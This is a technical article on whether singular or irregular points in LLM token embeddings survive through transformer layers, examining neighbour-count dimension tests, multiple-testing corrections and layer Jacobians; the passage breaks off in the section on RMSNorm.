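# Whether singularities in token embeddings persist or dissolve through transformer layers

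## Tokens, layers and what it means for a singularity to persist

A language model first splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters) from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. These vectors, called token embeddings, are the rows of the embedding matrix. Llemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, has 32,016 tokens and represents each with 4,096 numbers, so each token is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The cloud formed by all these points, or the shape behind it, is usually called the token subspace.

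Much research assumes the manifold hypothesis, which holds that such a cloud lies on or near a smooth surface of far lower dimension. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this on four open models (GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B). In each, they found between 33 and 68 irregular tokens, meaning tokens whose surroundings fail a statistical test of smoothness. The test covers only the embedding matrix, and the dozens of layers that follow may preserve the irregularities or smooth them out.

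### What a layer does to a vector

After looking up the embeddings, the model keeps one vector at each position in the text, and every later computation adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state. A layer makes two additions. In the arrangement that *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) writes out, with X standing for the vectors at all positions, they are:

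H = X + Attention(norm(X))

X_next = H + MLP(norm(H))

The attention update at each position depends on the vector there and on the vectors at earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position alone. RMSNorm, the normalisation in common use, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of coordinates (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). Two vectors that point the same way but differ in length therefore give a block the same input. RMSNorm applies only to the copy that enters the block, so the vectors in the stream keep their original lengths.

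Unrolling the two equations shows that the hidden state at any depth equals the initial vector plus all the updates so far, a decomposition that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally. The original embedding is therefore still a term in the sum at the last layer. Its irregular surroundings need not persist, because neighbouring tokens receive different updates, and these updates can grow much larger than the initial vectors.

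Some models normalise after each addition, and some run attention and the MLP in parallel, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) documents. A few recent models depart further from the outline. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one that replaces the running sum with a weighted sum of earlier outputs. The four models with known irregular tokens are older and have a single ordinary stream.

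### Smooth points and singular points

A manifold is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood like a piece of ordinary Euclidean space. A line is a manifold because the neighbourhood of each point is a short stretch of line. Two crossing lines meet this condition everywhere except at the crossing. Removing a point from a line splits its neighbourhood into two pieces, but removing the crossing point leaves four. Bending and stretching cannot turn four pieces into two, so the crossing remains a singularity however the figure is bent or stretched.

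A cusp is the sharp tip of a curve such as y² = x³, where two arms meet and share a tangent. Removing the tip leaves two pieces, just as removing a point from a line does, and a continuous deformation can straighten the curve. But the curve is not smooth at the tip, because it reverses direction there.

The third picture is a thread glued to the middle of a sheet of paper. Points on the sheet have two-dimensional neighbourhoods, points on the thread have one-dimensional neighbourhoods, and the point where they join has neither. Such a change of dimension affects how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, and Robinson and colleagues measure this growth rate.

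A stratified space consists of smooth pieces, possibly of different dimensions. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (Martinez, Tang and Lin, 2026) defines it as a finite union of compact manifolds, called strata. A point is singular if it lies on two strata and regular otherwise. This definition is stricter than common usage because it requires each stratum to be smooth, which excludes cusps.

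They also use a quantity called reach, which matters for interpreting the evidence on tokens. The reach of a shape is the largest distance such that every point closer to the shape than that has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because only its centre has more than one closest point on the circle. A tight hairpin bend has a small reach. Two crossing lines have reach zero, because a point midway between the arms has two closest points no matter how near the crossing it lies. A singularity is in this sense the limit of ever tighter bending, and it may be impossible to distinguish from a very tight bend using a finite sample, so the term "irregular token" covers both.

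Robinson and colleagues suggest that in Mistral-7B the tokens "ember" and "P" look like cusps, while ":" and "ly" look like pinch points, where the shape narrows to a point and widens again. They call these identifications putative, and caution is warranted because they come from a picture that projects 4,096 coordinates down to three. Projection can produce a cusp where none exists. For example, projecting the smooth space curve (t, t², t³) along its first axis gives the cusp y² = x³.

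### A shape inferred from finitely many points

A vocabulary is a finite set of isolated points, so strictly speaking it has no singularities. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that such a set has dimension zero. The same holds for the hidden states that a model computes from finite sequences of tokens. Crossings and cusps belong to a shape that researchers infer from the points. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) make this inference explicit in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, where they treat the embeddings as samples from a larger subspace that interpolates between them.

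A single smooth curve can pass through every token in the vocabulary if there is no limit on how sharply it can bend. Calling a token irregular therefore means that no smooth shape of moderate curvature fits the arrangement of its neighbours.

The result also depends on the scale of measurement. A strip of paper one centimetre wide and a metre long, covered evenly with dots, is two-dimensional, but its measured dimension changes with the radius used. Within a millimetre of a dot in the middle, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the radius, as on a surface. Within ten centimetres, it grows roughly in proportion to the radius, as on a line.

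In real embedding matrices, estimates of local dimension depend heavily on scale. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, ran Robinson and colleagues' released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. At small radii, the median local dimension fell from 507 to 41 when Quemy removed the tenth of the vocabulary with the shortest vectors, which cluster near the origin and appear in many other tokens' neighbour lists. At larger radii, the same removal only changed the median from 46 to 57. The test rejected smoothness at three tokens before the removal and two after it. The short vectors therefore largely explain the very high dimensions at small radii, but the few rejections need another explanation.

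Schulte and Rügamer measured last-token states in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and found that the distances to nearest neighbours grow with depth. A radius that separates near tokens from distant ones in the embedding matrix may contain no neighbours twenty layers later. Anyone repeating a test at a later layer therefore has to choose a new range of radii, and the result may depend on that choice.

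### Which points to compare

The embedding matrix holds one vector per token. After the first attention update, a token's hidden state also depends on its context, so "bank" has a different hidden state after "river" than after "savings". *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) defines the full cloud at a layer as all hidden states that token sequences can produce there. This set is very large, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion sequences of length two alone.

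Researchers take samples from this set, and their results can depend on which samples they take. Schulte and Rügamer took the last-token states of 10,000 prompts and found that the average cosine similarity between states (how closely they point the same way) hardly changes with depth. They contrast this with earlier work on the tokens within a single prompt, where similarity rises from layer to layer in Llama. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) follows tokens in sentences and groups them by part of speech. These samples suit the questions those researchers had, but none of them is the vocabulary carried through the layers.

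The difference matters for Mabrok's proposal, the main rival to the idea that singularities persist. Mabrok accepts that the raw embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis but argues that hidden states from the first layer onward lie on a smooth manifold, and supports this with dimension and curvature measurements in six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Even if those measurements describe the contextual cloud well, they do not show what happened to "ember". A cloud of states from running text can look smooth overall while a few dozen tokens still have unusual neighborhoods. The cloud could also be smooth only because contexts have filled the gaps between the original embeddings.

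Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, makes the opposite simplification by treating each layer as a map from single vectors to single vectors. The cloud at a given layer is then the result of applying these maps in sequence to the embedding matrix. This would make comparison easy, but it ignores attention's dependence on the other positions. Carbone also credits Robinson and colleagues with showing that each layer preserves the types of singularities. Their theorem is about the model's output, not the cloud at each layer, and it applies to generic transformers under conditions on dimension.

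The simple picture holds when the preceding text is fixed and only the last token varies. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting function the one-step map. It takes each token in the vocabulary to its hidden state at a chosen layer, given that prefix. In a model that generates text from left to right, earlier positions never receive information from later ones, so their states stay the same whichever token comes last. Each layer therefore acts on the last position as a map from one vector to one vector, and Carbone's formula becomes correct for that prefix. If the model adds a position vector to the embedding at the start, as GPT-2 does, every candidate for the last token gets the same position vector, which shifts all their embeddings equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

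At every layer, the one-step map gives a cloud with one labelled point per token, which can be compared directly with the embedding matrix. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two tokens almost surely never map to the same point. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, use the same method from outside the model. They hold the prefix constant, vary the last token and record the responses. Every result is relative to the chosen prefix, and most of the vocabulary would never follow most prefixes in real text. An irregularity might survive after one prefix and vanish after another, so a serious test would need many prefixes.

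### Three senses of persistence

Even with comparable clouds, "the singularity persists" can mean three things.

In the topological sense, a singularity persists if the inferred shape still has its singular point after the layer has acted on it. If the layer's map is continuous and one-to-one on the shape, and its inverse is also continuous, then a crossing stays a crossing and the thread stays attached to the sheet. Such a map, called a homeomorphism, preserves dimension and the number of separate clusters, but not necessarily distances. It can, however, remove a cusp. Discarding the x-coordinate sends the curve y² = x³ one-to-one onto a straight line, so the tip disappears although no two points have merged. To guarantee that a cusp survives, the map must also have a smooth inverse. Robinson, Dey and Sweet argued in 2024 that transformer blocks must preserve the dimensions they observed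 because the blocks are continuous, but continuity alone doesn't guarantee this, since a continuous map can flatten a sheet onto a line.

In the second, metric sense, a singularity persists if it remains visible at the distances that matter. Suppose a layer shrinks the vertical direction a thousandfold. Two lines that crossed at right angles still cross, but one unit away from the crossing they are now only about 0.0014 units apart. If the sample points are a hundredth of a unit apart, the two lines will look like a single line, so the singularity is gone for practical purposes even though it still exists in theory. A layer can also do the reverse by folding a smooth region into a hairpin that then fails the test. Any test based on distances between points, including that of Robinson and colleagues, gives a metric answer, and drawing topological conclusions from it requires further assumptions.

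The third sense is identity, meaning that the same tokens are irregular at both layers. A layer might leave the number of irregular tokens unchanged but replace every one of them. Similar counts don't imply shared tokens even when two models have identical vocabularies, as Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B do. Robinson and colleagues found 33 irregular tokens in one and 40 in the other, yet no Latin-script word or fragment appears on both lists. Between two layers of one model, the overlap would be easy to compare with chance. If 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens failed the test at each layer and the two sets were independent, the expected overlap would be about 0.09 of a token, so even three or four shared tokens would be hard to explain by chance.

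## How irregular tokens are detected in the embedding matrix

Robinson and colleagues find irregular tokens by counting neighbours. They measure the distance from one token to every other token and count how many lie within a radius r. If the points lie evenly on a flat surface of dimension d, this count N(r) is proportional to r^d. Taking logarithms gives

log N(r) = d · log r + constant

so a plot of log N against log r is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A break in the line means that the neighbourhood looks different at different distances, and the test looks for breaks too large to be sampling noise.

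Each neighbour supplies one point on the plot. If the tenth-nearest token lies at distance 3.7, the plot has a point at (log 3.7, log 10). A regression over a stretch of these points gives the slope. The calculation requires the distance between every pair of tokens, which is why Robinson and colleagues used models with public weights. The calculation took about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor, and the tests took a few minutes more. The procedure works on any cloud of points, so a researcher could run it on the hidden states at a later layer.

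### A narrow strip

The paper strip, one centimetre wide and a metre long, also shows how a break arises. Suppose it has 100 evenly spread dots per square centimetre, and we start counting from a dot halfway across its width and far from both ends.

| Radius (cm) | Dots within the radius | Average slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | – |
| 0.5 | 79 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 191 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 998 | 1.0 |
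| 10 | 1,999 | 1.0 |

The slope starts to fall at half a centimetre, where the disc around the dot reaches both edges of the strip. Beyond that, the disc gains dots only along the strip's length. Robinson and colleagues use a similar strip as an example, and the counts from a random sample of its points closely follow the theoretical curve.

The slope falls from 2 to 1 even though the paper is smooth everywhere, so a fall in slope can come from the edges of a narrow shape without any singularity. A rise is harder to produce. Suppose the thread glued to a sheet stands upright, and the ball is centred on a dot on the thread one centimetre above the join. Up to a radius of one centimetre, the ball contains only thread and the slope is 1. Beyond that, the ball reaches the sheet, the count climbs steeply, and the slope rises.

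### Fibre bundles and the volume theorem

The strip is a simple fibre bundle. Its long direction is the base, and the short line across the strip at each point of the base is a fibre. In general, a fibre bundle is a space T with a smooth map p onto a smaller space S, such that the fibres (the sets of points that p sends to the same place in S) all have the same shape. Robinson and colleagues use "fibre bundle" for a slightly broader object, a fibered manifold, which requires only that the matrix of derivatives of p has full rank everywhere. This means that a small move in T can produce a small move in any direction in S.

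They suggest reading the base as signal and the fibres as noise, so that a token's vector combines large-scale variation between tokens with small-scale variation around them. The token subspace can be a fibre bundle only if the small-scale variation has the same number of dimensions around every token.

Their volume theorem describes how balls grow in such a space. It assumes that T is compact, possibly with a boundary, and sits smoothly in the model's vector space with reach τ. Each point ψ then has a radius ρ, no larger than τ, such that the volume V(r) of the ball around ψ satisfies

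V(r) = O(r^dim T) for r ≤ ρ

V(r) = V(ρ) + O((r − ρ)^dim S) for r ≥ ρ

when r is small. The symbol O means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor". In the strip, T has dimension 2, S has dimension 1, and ρ is the distance from the dot to the nearest edge. Since S never has more dimensions than T, the slope can fall as the radius grows but should not rise. Strictly, an upper bound on volume does not fix the slope of a curve. For small balls a classical result on manifolds supplies the exact growth rate, but at larger radii the straight segments are more of a working model. In the strip the slope bends gradually after the half-centimetre mark and has no sharp corner.

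The reach matters because a ball wider than the reach may pick up points from another fold of the same surface, which would add to the count without giving any information about dimension. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) had already built a test of whether data fit some manifold of a given dimension with bounded volume and reach. According to Robinson and colleagues, nobody can run that test in practice because it leaves key constants unspecified.

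### The three tests

Robinson and colleagues look for two breaks in each token's curve, one at a smaller and one at a larger radius, and apply three tests with a significance level of 0.001:

- The manifold test rejects if the slope changes significantly in either direction, because a manifold without a boundary should keep one slope at radii below its reach.
- The small-radius fibre-bundle test rejects if the slope rises significantly at the smaller break.
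- The large-radius fibre-bundle test rejects if the slope rises significantly at the larger break.

Three symbols from GPT-2 illustrate the outcomes. The curve for "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The curve for "¢" bends downwards at a radius of about 3.9, which counts against a manifold but not against a fibre bundle. The curve for "$" breaks at 3.8 and again, upwards, at 4.0. None of the three reaches the 0.001 level or appears in the final lists, so they are only illustrations.

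The results for the four models were as follows.

| Model | Vocabulary | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections, smaller radius | Fibre-bundle rejections, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

In the published paper's abstract, Robinson and colleagues call rejections frequent. The 195 manifold rejections amount to about one token in 840. Every token that fails a fibre-bundle test also fails the manifold test, so only 23 of the 195 show a significant rise in slope. The slope falls for the other 172, as it does for the smooth strip.

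The failing tokens are a mixed group. GPT-2's list includes "chemist", "Disney", "playground" and "uddled", Llemma's includes "clojure", "grep" and "Heaven", and Mistral's includes "ember", "URL" and several Chinese characters. Robinson and colleagues summarise GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only begin a word, but they mark only 45 of the 68 entries that way. They describe Pythia's as nearly all fragments or short meaningless strings, but the list includes more than twenty whole words, among them "psychotic", "Hebrew", "chairman" and "radiological". We can't tell from either pattern whether one kind of token is especially prone to fail without knowing how common that kind is in the whole vocabulary.

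They also report that fibre-bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii, and connect this with words that have several meanings. The counts do not support this pattern overall, since the four models together have 13 rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones. Mistral and Llemma do have more rejections at larger radii, but they have only four rejections between them.

### How the estimates change with the radius

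The slopes vary far more than the number of rejections. In 2024, Robinson and colleagues estimated one dimension per token from a single band of radii in three of the same models. The table shows those estimates next to the later ones at two ranges. Each cell gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile. The 2024 figures leave out tokens that contain a digit.

| Model | 2024 study | 2025, smaller radii | 2025, larger radii |
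|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 384 / 498 / 566 | 20 / 389 / 531 | 8 / 14 / 32 |
| Llemma-7B | 9.4 / 10.5 / 11.2 | 4,096 / 4,096 / 4,096 | 8 / 11 / 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.1 / 5.6 / 6.1 | 9 / 48 / 220 | 5 / 6 / 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | – | 2 / 108 / 235 | 2 / 5 / 145 |

The 2024 figure for GPT-2 resembles the later small-radius figure, while those for Llemma and Mistral resemble the large-radius ones, probably because of the choice of band. In 2024 Robinson and colleagues skipped the smallest neighbourhoods, where counts are noisy, and started the regression at 10 tokens in GPT-2, 100 in Llemma and 150 in Mistral. They started higher in Llemma and Mistral because about the first 100 and 150 neighbours, respectively, of the tokens they plotted all lay at the same distance, which they suspected was due to rounding of the coordinates. When many neighbours share a distance, the curve runs straight up and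 its slope has no upper limit. Llemma's small-radius figure of 4,096 equals the number of coordinates in the model, so it looks like a cap on such slopes and should not count as a measured dimension.

Small errors in distance also affect steep slopes much more, because the neighbour count rises over a narrower range of radii. With a slope of 389, the radius grows by only 1.2 per cent as the count goes from 10 neighbours to 1,000, compared with 39 per cent for a slope of 14. Quemy found that GPT-2's small-radius dimensions also depend heavily on a cluster of short vectors near the origin.

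The quartiles imply that the estimated dimension falls sharply between small and large radii for many tokens. In GPT-2, at least half the tokens have a small-radius dimension of 389 or more, and at least three quarters have a large-radius dimension of 32 or less, so at least a quarter of the vocabulary, or some 12,500 tokens, must meet both conditions. In Llemma, by the same reasoning, the dimension falls from 4,096 to 14 or less for at least half the tokens. Yet only 68 tokens in GPT-2 and 33 in Llemma fail the manifold test, which is supposed to reject when the slope changes. Either the test treats most of these falls as noise, or many of them lie outside the radii where it applies. In both cases, passing the test is no sign that a token has a smooth neighbourhood, and Robinson and colleagues stress that a failure to reject is uninformative. The tokens that passed are therefore not a ready-made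 smooth comparison group for studies that follow irregular tokens through later layers.

### Dimension and curvature in the 2024 study

Curvature also affects the count. On a curved space of dimension n, the volume of a small ball is approximately

V(r) ≈ K · r^n · (1 − Ric · r² / (6(n + 2)))

where K is a constant and Ric is the Ricci scalar curvature, a number that measures how much faster or slower small balls grow than in flat space. Where the curvature is negative, as on a saddle, they grow faster. In 2024 Robinson and colleagues first fitted a straight line to obtain n and K, then estimated the curvature from what the line left unexplained.

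They found negative curvature in all three models, with medians of −63 in GPT-2, −169 in Llemma and −5,036 in Mistral (again excluding tokens that contain digits). These medians can't be used to rank the models by how curved they are, because curvature has units of one over distance squared. Halving every vector's length would quadruple the curvature without changing the shape.

The method estimated dimension well on known shapes. With distances measured along the surface, the median estimate was 0.98 for a circle and 1.97 for a sphere. The curvature estimates were less reliable. On a sphere with a true curvature of 2, half the estimates fell between 1.71 and 2.41, but on a flat disc of radius 0.5, where the true curvature is 0, the quartiles were −65 and 117. So a quarter of the points on the disc received a curvature below GPT-2's median. The estimates for tens of thousands of tokens are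 consistently negative, which is harder to dismiss as noise, though an uneven spread of tokens could bend the curves in the same direction.

Dimension varied with the kind of token. GPT-2's 1,694 tokens with digits had a median dimension of 15.8, against 498 for the others. On a later poster, Robinson and colleagues label three peaks in GPT-2's distribution. The lowest contains numbers, months, weekdays and compass directions, the middle one contains single English words, and the highest contains mostly word fragments. Many of the digit tokens in Llemma and Mistral had dimension zero, meaning that no other token lay near them. Comparisons in these two models are less reliable because they have only 44 and 31 digit tokens, respectively.

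Robinson and colleagues concluded from these differences that the token subspace is a stratified space whose pieces meet. Different dimensions alone cannot show that the pieces meet, since a sheet of paper and a thread lying apart also have different dimensions, but neither has a singular point. As evidence that the pieces connect, they pointed to abrupt changes of dimension within single blobs of a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture designed to keep neighbours together. t-SNE tends to push separate groups apart but can also merge them, so a blob is weak evidence of a connected piece in 4,096 dimensions. Breaks in individual curves bear more directly on singularities, and the 2025 tests were built to assess those breaks.

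### How many rejections could be chance

A test at the 0.001 level wrongly rejects one true hypothesis in a thousand. Even if every neighbourhood were smooth, testing every token in a vocabulary would give about 50 false rejections in GPT-2, 32 in Llemma, 32 in Mistral and 50 in Pythia. The reported counts are 68 for GPT-2, 33 for Llemma, 40 for Mistral and 54 for Pythia.

The fairness of this comparison depends on whether the p-values are already corrected for the number of tests. Robinson and colleagues write in a table caption that they report the smallest p-value for each test "accounting for multiple testing", but they name no correction procedure in the methods section or appendix of the version with three tests. The smallest values in that table match those in the token-by-token lists apart from rounding, so if the caption is right, the listed values are corrected too, and all 195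 rejections would be very secure.

Most likely, the listed p-values are uncorrected and most of the weaker rejections are due to chance. Uncorrected p-values that arise by chance are spread evenly, so nine tenths of those below 0.001 should lie above 0.0001. For the four vocabularies together, this gives an expected 148 tokens between 0.0001 and 0.001, and the lists contain 147. The agreement is looser within single models (Llemma has 18 where chance would give 29), but there is no reason to expect corrected p-values to come near these totals.

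However, 48 tokens have p-values below 0.0001, where chance would give about 16. The next table shows this excess by model and how many rejections remain after two standard corrections, if the listed values are uncorrected. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tokens, which limits the risk of even one false rejection. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and aims to keep false rejections to 5 per cent of all rejections.

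| Model | Listed p below 0.0001 | Expected by chance | Left after Bonferroni | Left after Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llemma-7B | 15 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 12 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Seven tokens remain under the strict Bonferroni correction and 15 under the more lenient one. Mistral's "ember", whose neighbourhood appears to have a cusp in the published picture, narrowly misses the Bonferroni cut-off (its p-value is 0.0000020 and the limit is 0.0000016) but passes the lenient correction. Quemy's run is consistent with this, since its three rejections among 4,000 GPT-2 tokens are close to the four expected by chance.

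Even these numbers could be too generous, for two reasons. First, "Laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice in GPT-2's list, which suggests that a token can fail at either break, so the number of tests may be closer to twice the number of tokens. Second, the p-values may be too small. Each count on the curve includes all the smaller counts, so errors at neighbouring points are not independent, and a regression that treats them as independent overstates its precision. Running the test on as many points as there are tokens, sampled from a smooth surface of similar dimension, would show how often it rejects by mistake, but the three-test version does not report this rate.

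The fibre-bundle tests are more reliable in one respect. If slopes neither rose nor fell, chance would produce about 50 significant rises per test in GPT-2, but the two tests found 12 and 7. Where the slope normally falls, a false rise is much rarer than one in a thousand, so the few rises that occur deserve more attention than their p-values alone would justify.

### What a rejection can establish

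A rejection is evidence against a smooth surface only at radii below the reach, and the reach of a token subspace is unknown and difficult to estimate from a sample. Robinson and colleagues estimated it by looking at the curves of randomly selected tokens and judging how far the theorem could plausibly apply. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, some of the breaks occur at radii beyond it, and a smooth surface could still fit, though it would have to bend sharply.

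They also acknowledge that a rejection does not identify what is wrong with a neighbourhood. A cusp, a crossing or a thread joined to a sheet could each cause one. At one point they write that rejecting regularity implies singularity, but their definition of an irregularity includes high curvature, which can occur without a singularity.

Uneven density could also make a token fail the test. The method assumes that tokens are spread fairly evenly, so that counting them measures volume. Suppose instead that tokens lie along a straight line, and that their density at distance x from the centre is proportional to 1 + (x/a)², for some fixed length a. The number of tokens within r of the centre is then proportional to r + r³/(3a²). The log-log slope is close to 1 at radii much smaller than a and approaches 3 at radii much larger than a. Such a line would fail a fibre-bundle test although it has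 no curvature or singularity. Real vocabularies do have dense regions, such as the short vectors near GPT-2's origin, and the count around a token some distance from such a region jumps when the radius reaches it.

Only one of the seven tokens that remain after the Bonferroni correction, GPT-2's "Xan", also shows a rise in slope. Its p-value is about 0.00000003 in both the manifold test and the large-radius fibre-bundle test. It is therefore the best-supported candidate to follow into later layers, although the rise could come from a dense region nearby.

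## What normalisation, attention and MLP blocks do to a neighbourhood

When "Xan" and one of its neighbours in GPT-2's embedding matrix are each used as the last token after the same prefix, their vectors start a small distance apart. Each layer changes the distances between "Xan" and its neighbours, and these changes determine whether its neighbourhood still looks irregular in later layers.

An attention or MLP block, together with the normalisation in front of it, adds an update F(x) to the vector x. If the neighbour's vector is x + δ, the difference between the two after the update is

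δ_new = δ + F(x + δ) − F(x) ≈ (I + J) δ

J is the Jacobian of the block at x, the matrix of its partial derivatives. I is the identity matrix and represents the residual connection, which carries the difference forward unchanged. A layer has two blocks, so it multiplies the difference by two matrices of the form I + J, one after the other. The approximation holds for small differences. For tokens further apart, it becomes exact if J is instead the average Jacobian along the straight line between them.

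The matrix I + J turns a small ball around x into an ellipsoid whose half-axes, relative to the ball's radius, have lengths equal to the matrix's singular values. A singular value above 1 stretches a direction, one below 1 squeezes it, and zero flattens it. If all the singular values are equal, every distance changes by the same factor, and the log-log plot of neighbour counts shifts sideways without changing its slope. The estimated dimension therefore changes only if the layer stretches or squeezes some directions more than others.

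Folding brings together points that were some distance apart, so it can't be detected from the Jacobian at a single point. Suppose the residual stream holds just one number, x, and the block adds F(x) = −2 · max(x, 0) to it. Negative numbers stay where they are and positive numbers change sign, so 1 and −1 both end up at −1. The map folds the line at zero, even though it preserves distances exactly within each half.

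### When an update can be undone

The Lipschitz constant L of an update F is the smallest number for which F(x) and F(y) are never more than L times as far apart as x and y. The layer adds the update to its input, giving x + F(x). If L is below 1, the update cannot cancel the difference between two points. Their new distance is between (1 − L) and (1 + L) times the old one, so no two points can merge. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) gives these bounds for the layer and its inverse. To recover x from the output y, one starts with any guess and repeatedly replaces it with y − F(guess), which multiplies the error by at most L each time. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) applies the condition to transformers, where a layer is invertible if its attention block and its MLP both have Lipschitz constants below 1. A constant of exactly 1 is not enough, since the update F(x)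 = −max(x, 0) has that constant and the resulting layer sends every positive number to zero.

Trained blocks do not appear to meet this condition. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded, according to *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). In the same paper, a numerical attempt to invert attention with its residual connection failed when one input vector was zero and the others were random, although this does not prove that no inverse exists. Normalisation keeps the inputs bounded in real models, so the size of the constant has to be measured. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), Jaca, Török and Benedek measured the blocks of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found that the largest singular value of the Jacobian exceeds 1 at every layer, for both attention and the MLP. However, they took these Jacobians at the normalised input, and normalisation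 may already have shrunk differences between inputs before they reach the block.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes the Jacobian of whole layers, including normalisation, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. In Llama's early layers, the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest. If both updates in a layer had Lipschitz constants below 0.998, this ratio would stay below a million. So the condition either fails there or holds so narrowly that it guarantees almost nothing.

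A layer that fails the condition may still be invertible. For example, the update F(x) = 5x has a constant of 5, but the layer's output is x + F(x) = 6x, which is invertible. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem that tokens almost surely never merge does not depend on the condition.

Even when the condition is met, distances within a neighbourhood can change greatly. The bounds on how much each update can shrink or stretch distances multiply with depth, and *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) points this out for the upper bound. In a model with 32 layers and 64 updates, each with a Lipschitz constant L of 0.5, a distance could shrink by a factor of 10¹⁹ or grow by a factor of 10¹¹. At points in GPT-2 where the local dimension is 389, the tenth and thousandth neighbours differ in distance by only 1.2 per cent, so a single update with L as small as 0.006 could swap their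 order.

### A squeezed patch and a squeezed crossing

Suppose 10,000 points are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 2, and a layer squeezes the vertical direction a hundredfold, turning the square into a strip of length 2 and width 0.02. The table gives the expected number of points within each radius of the centre.

| Radius | Points before the squeeze | Points after the squeeze |
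|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 | 998 |
| 0.2 | 314 | 1,999 |
| 0.4 | 1,257 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 5,027 | 8,000 |

Suppose a residual update subtracts 99 per cent of the vertical coordinate of every point in a square. Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood quadruples the number of points in it before the update, but only doubles it afterwards, so the measured dimension falls from 2 to 1. The topology does not change, because multiplying the vertical coordinate by 100 restores the square. The update has a Lipschitz constant of 0.99, which is below 1 and therefore satisfies the condition for invertibility.

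The second dimension is still visible at radii below 0.01, where the strip contains about 79 neighbours. A regression that starts at the 150th neighbour, as Robinson and colleagues' did for Mistral in 2024, would miss it. With 100 points instead of 10,000, the expected number of neighbours within 0.01 falls below one, so counting neighbours cannot reveal the second dimension. If the points are dense enough, the squeeze adds a bend to the plot, so it could also make a smooth point fail the manifold test.

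For example, we can place points every 0.05 along the horizontal axis on the lines y = x and y = −x, and count those within a given radius of (1, 1). Between radii 0.5 and 1, the ball contains only one line and the slope is 1. The ball reaches the other line at radius 1.41, and the count climbs from 28 at radius 1 to 96 at radius 2, an average slope of 1.8. The fibre-bundle tests look for this kind of rise in slope. After a hundredfold vertical squeeze, the other line passes 0.02 below the starting point, closer than the next point on the same line. The count is then about 80 at radius 1 and 160 at radius 2, so the slope is 1 throughout, even though the lines still cross.

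The slope measured from the crossing point itself is 1 both before and after the squeeze, because all four arms add points at a constant rate. A neighbour-counting test can detect this crossing only from a point some way along an arm. The token that fails the test at one layer may therefore not be the one nearest the singularity, and a squeeze can change which tokens can fail.

Trained layers do treat directions this unequally. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the largest singular values were 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. When they multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers, the product's effective rank, which measures how many directions account for most of its output, was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo, which has the same maximum, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 after. So even the untrained network concentrates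 differences in a small share of the directions, and training reduces the effective rank about a further eightfold.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions survive from start to end, but a low effective rank does not require any direction to disappear. A matrix that stretches one direction a thousandfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of about 1.06. It would still stretch a round cloud so much that a neighbour-counting test would measure it as a line, which is the metric kind of smoothing. Their calculation also runs each token alone, so it omits the influence of a prefix. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses real prompts and fits power laws to the leading singular values of Jacobians from the middle block to the last in four other models.

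The output depends on even fewer differences between hidden states. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, moved hidden states by equal distances in different directions. At almost every layer, moves along the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive changed it by orders of magnitude more than moves along the remaining directions. If the two arms of a crossing differ only in the insensitive directions, the crossing can be present in the hidden states but have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

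### Normalisation

For RMSNorm, leaving aside its learned scaling, the Jacobian is

J_norm = (1/s) · (I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

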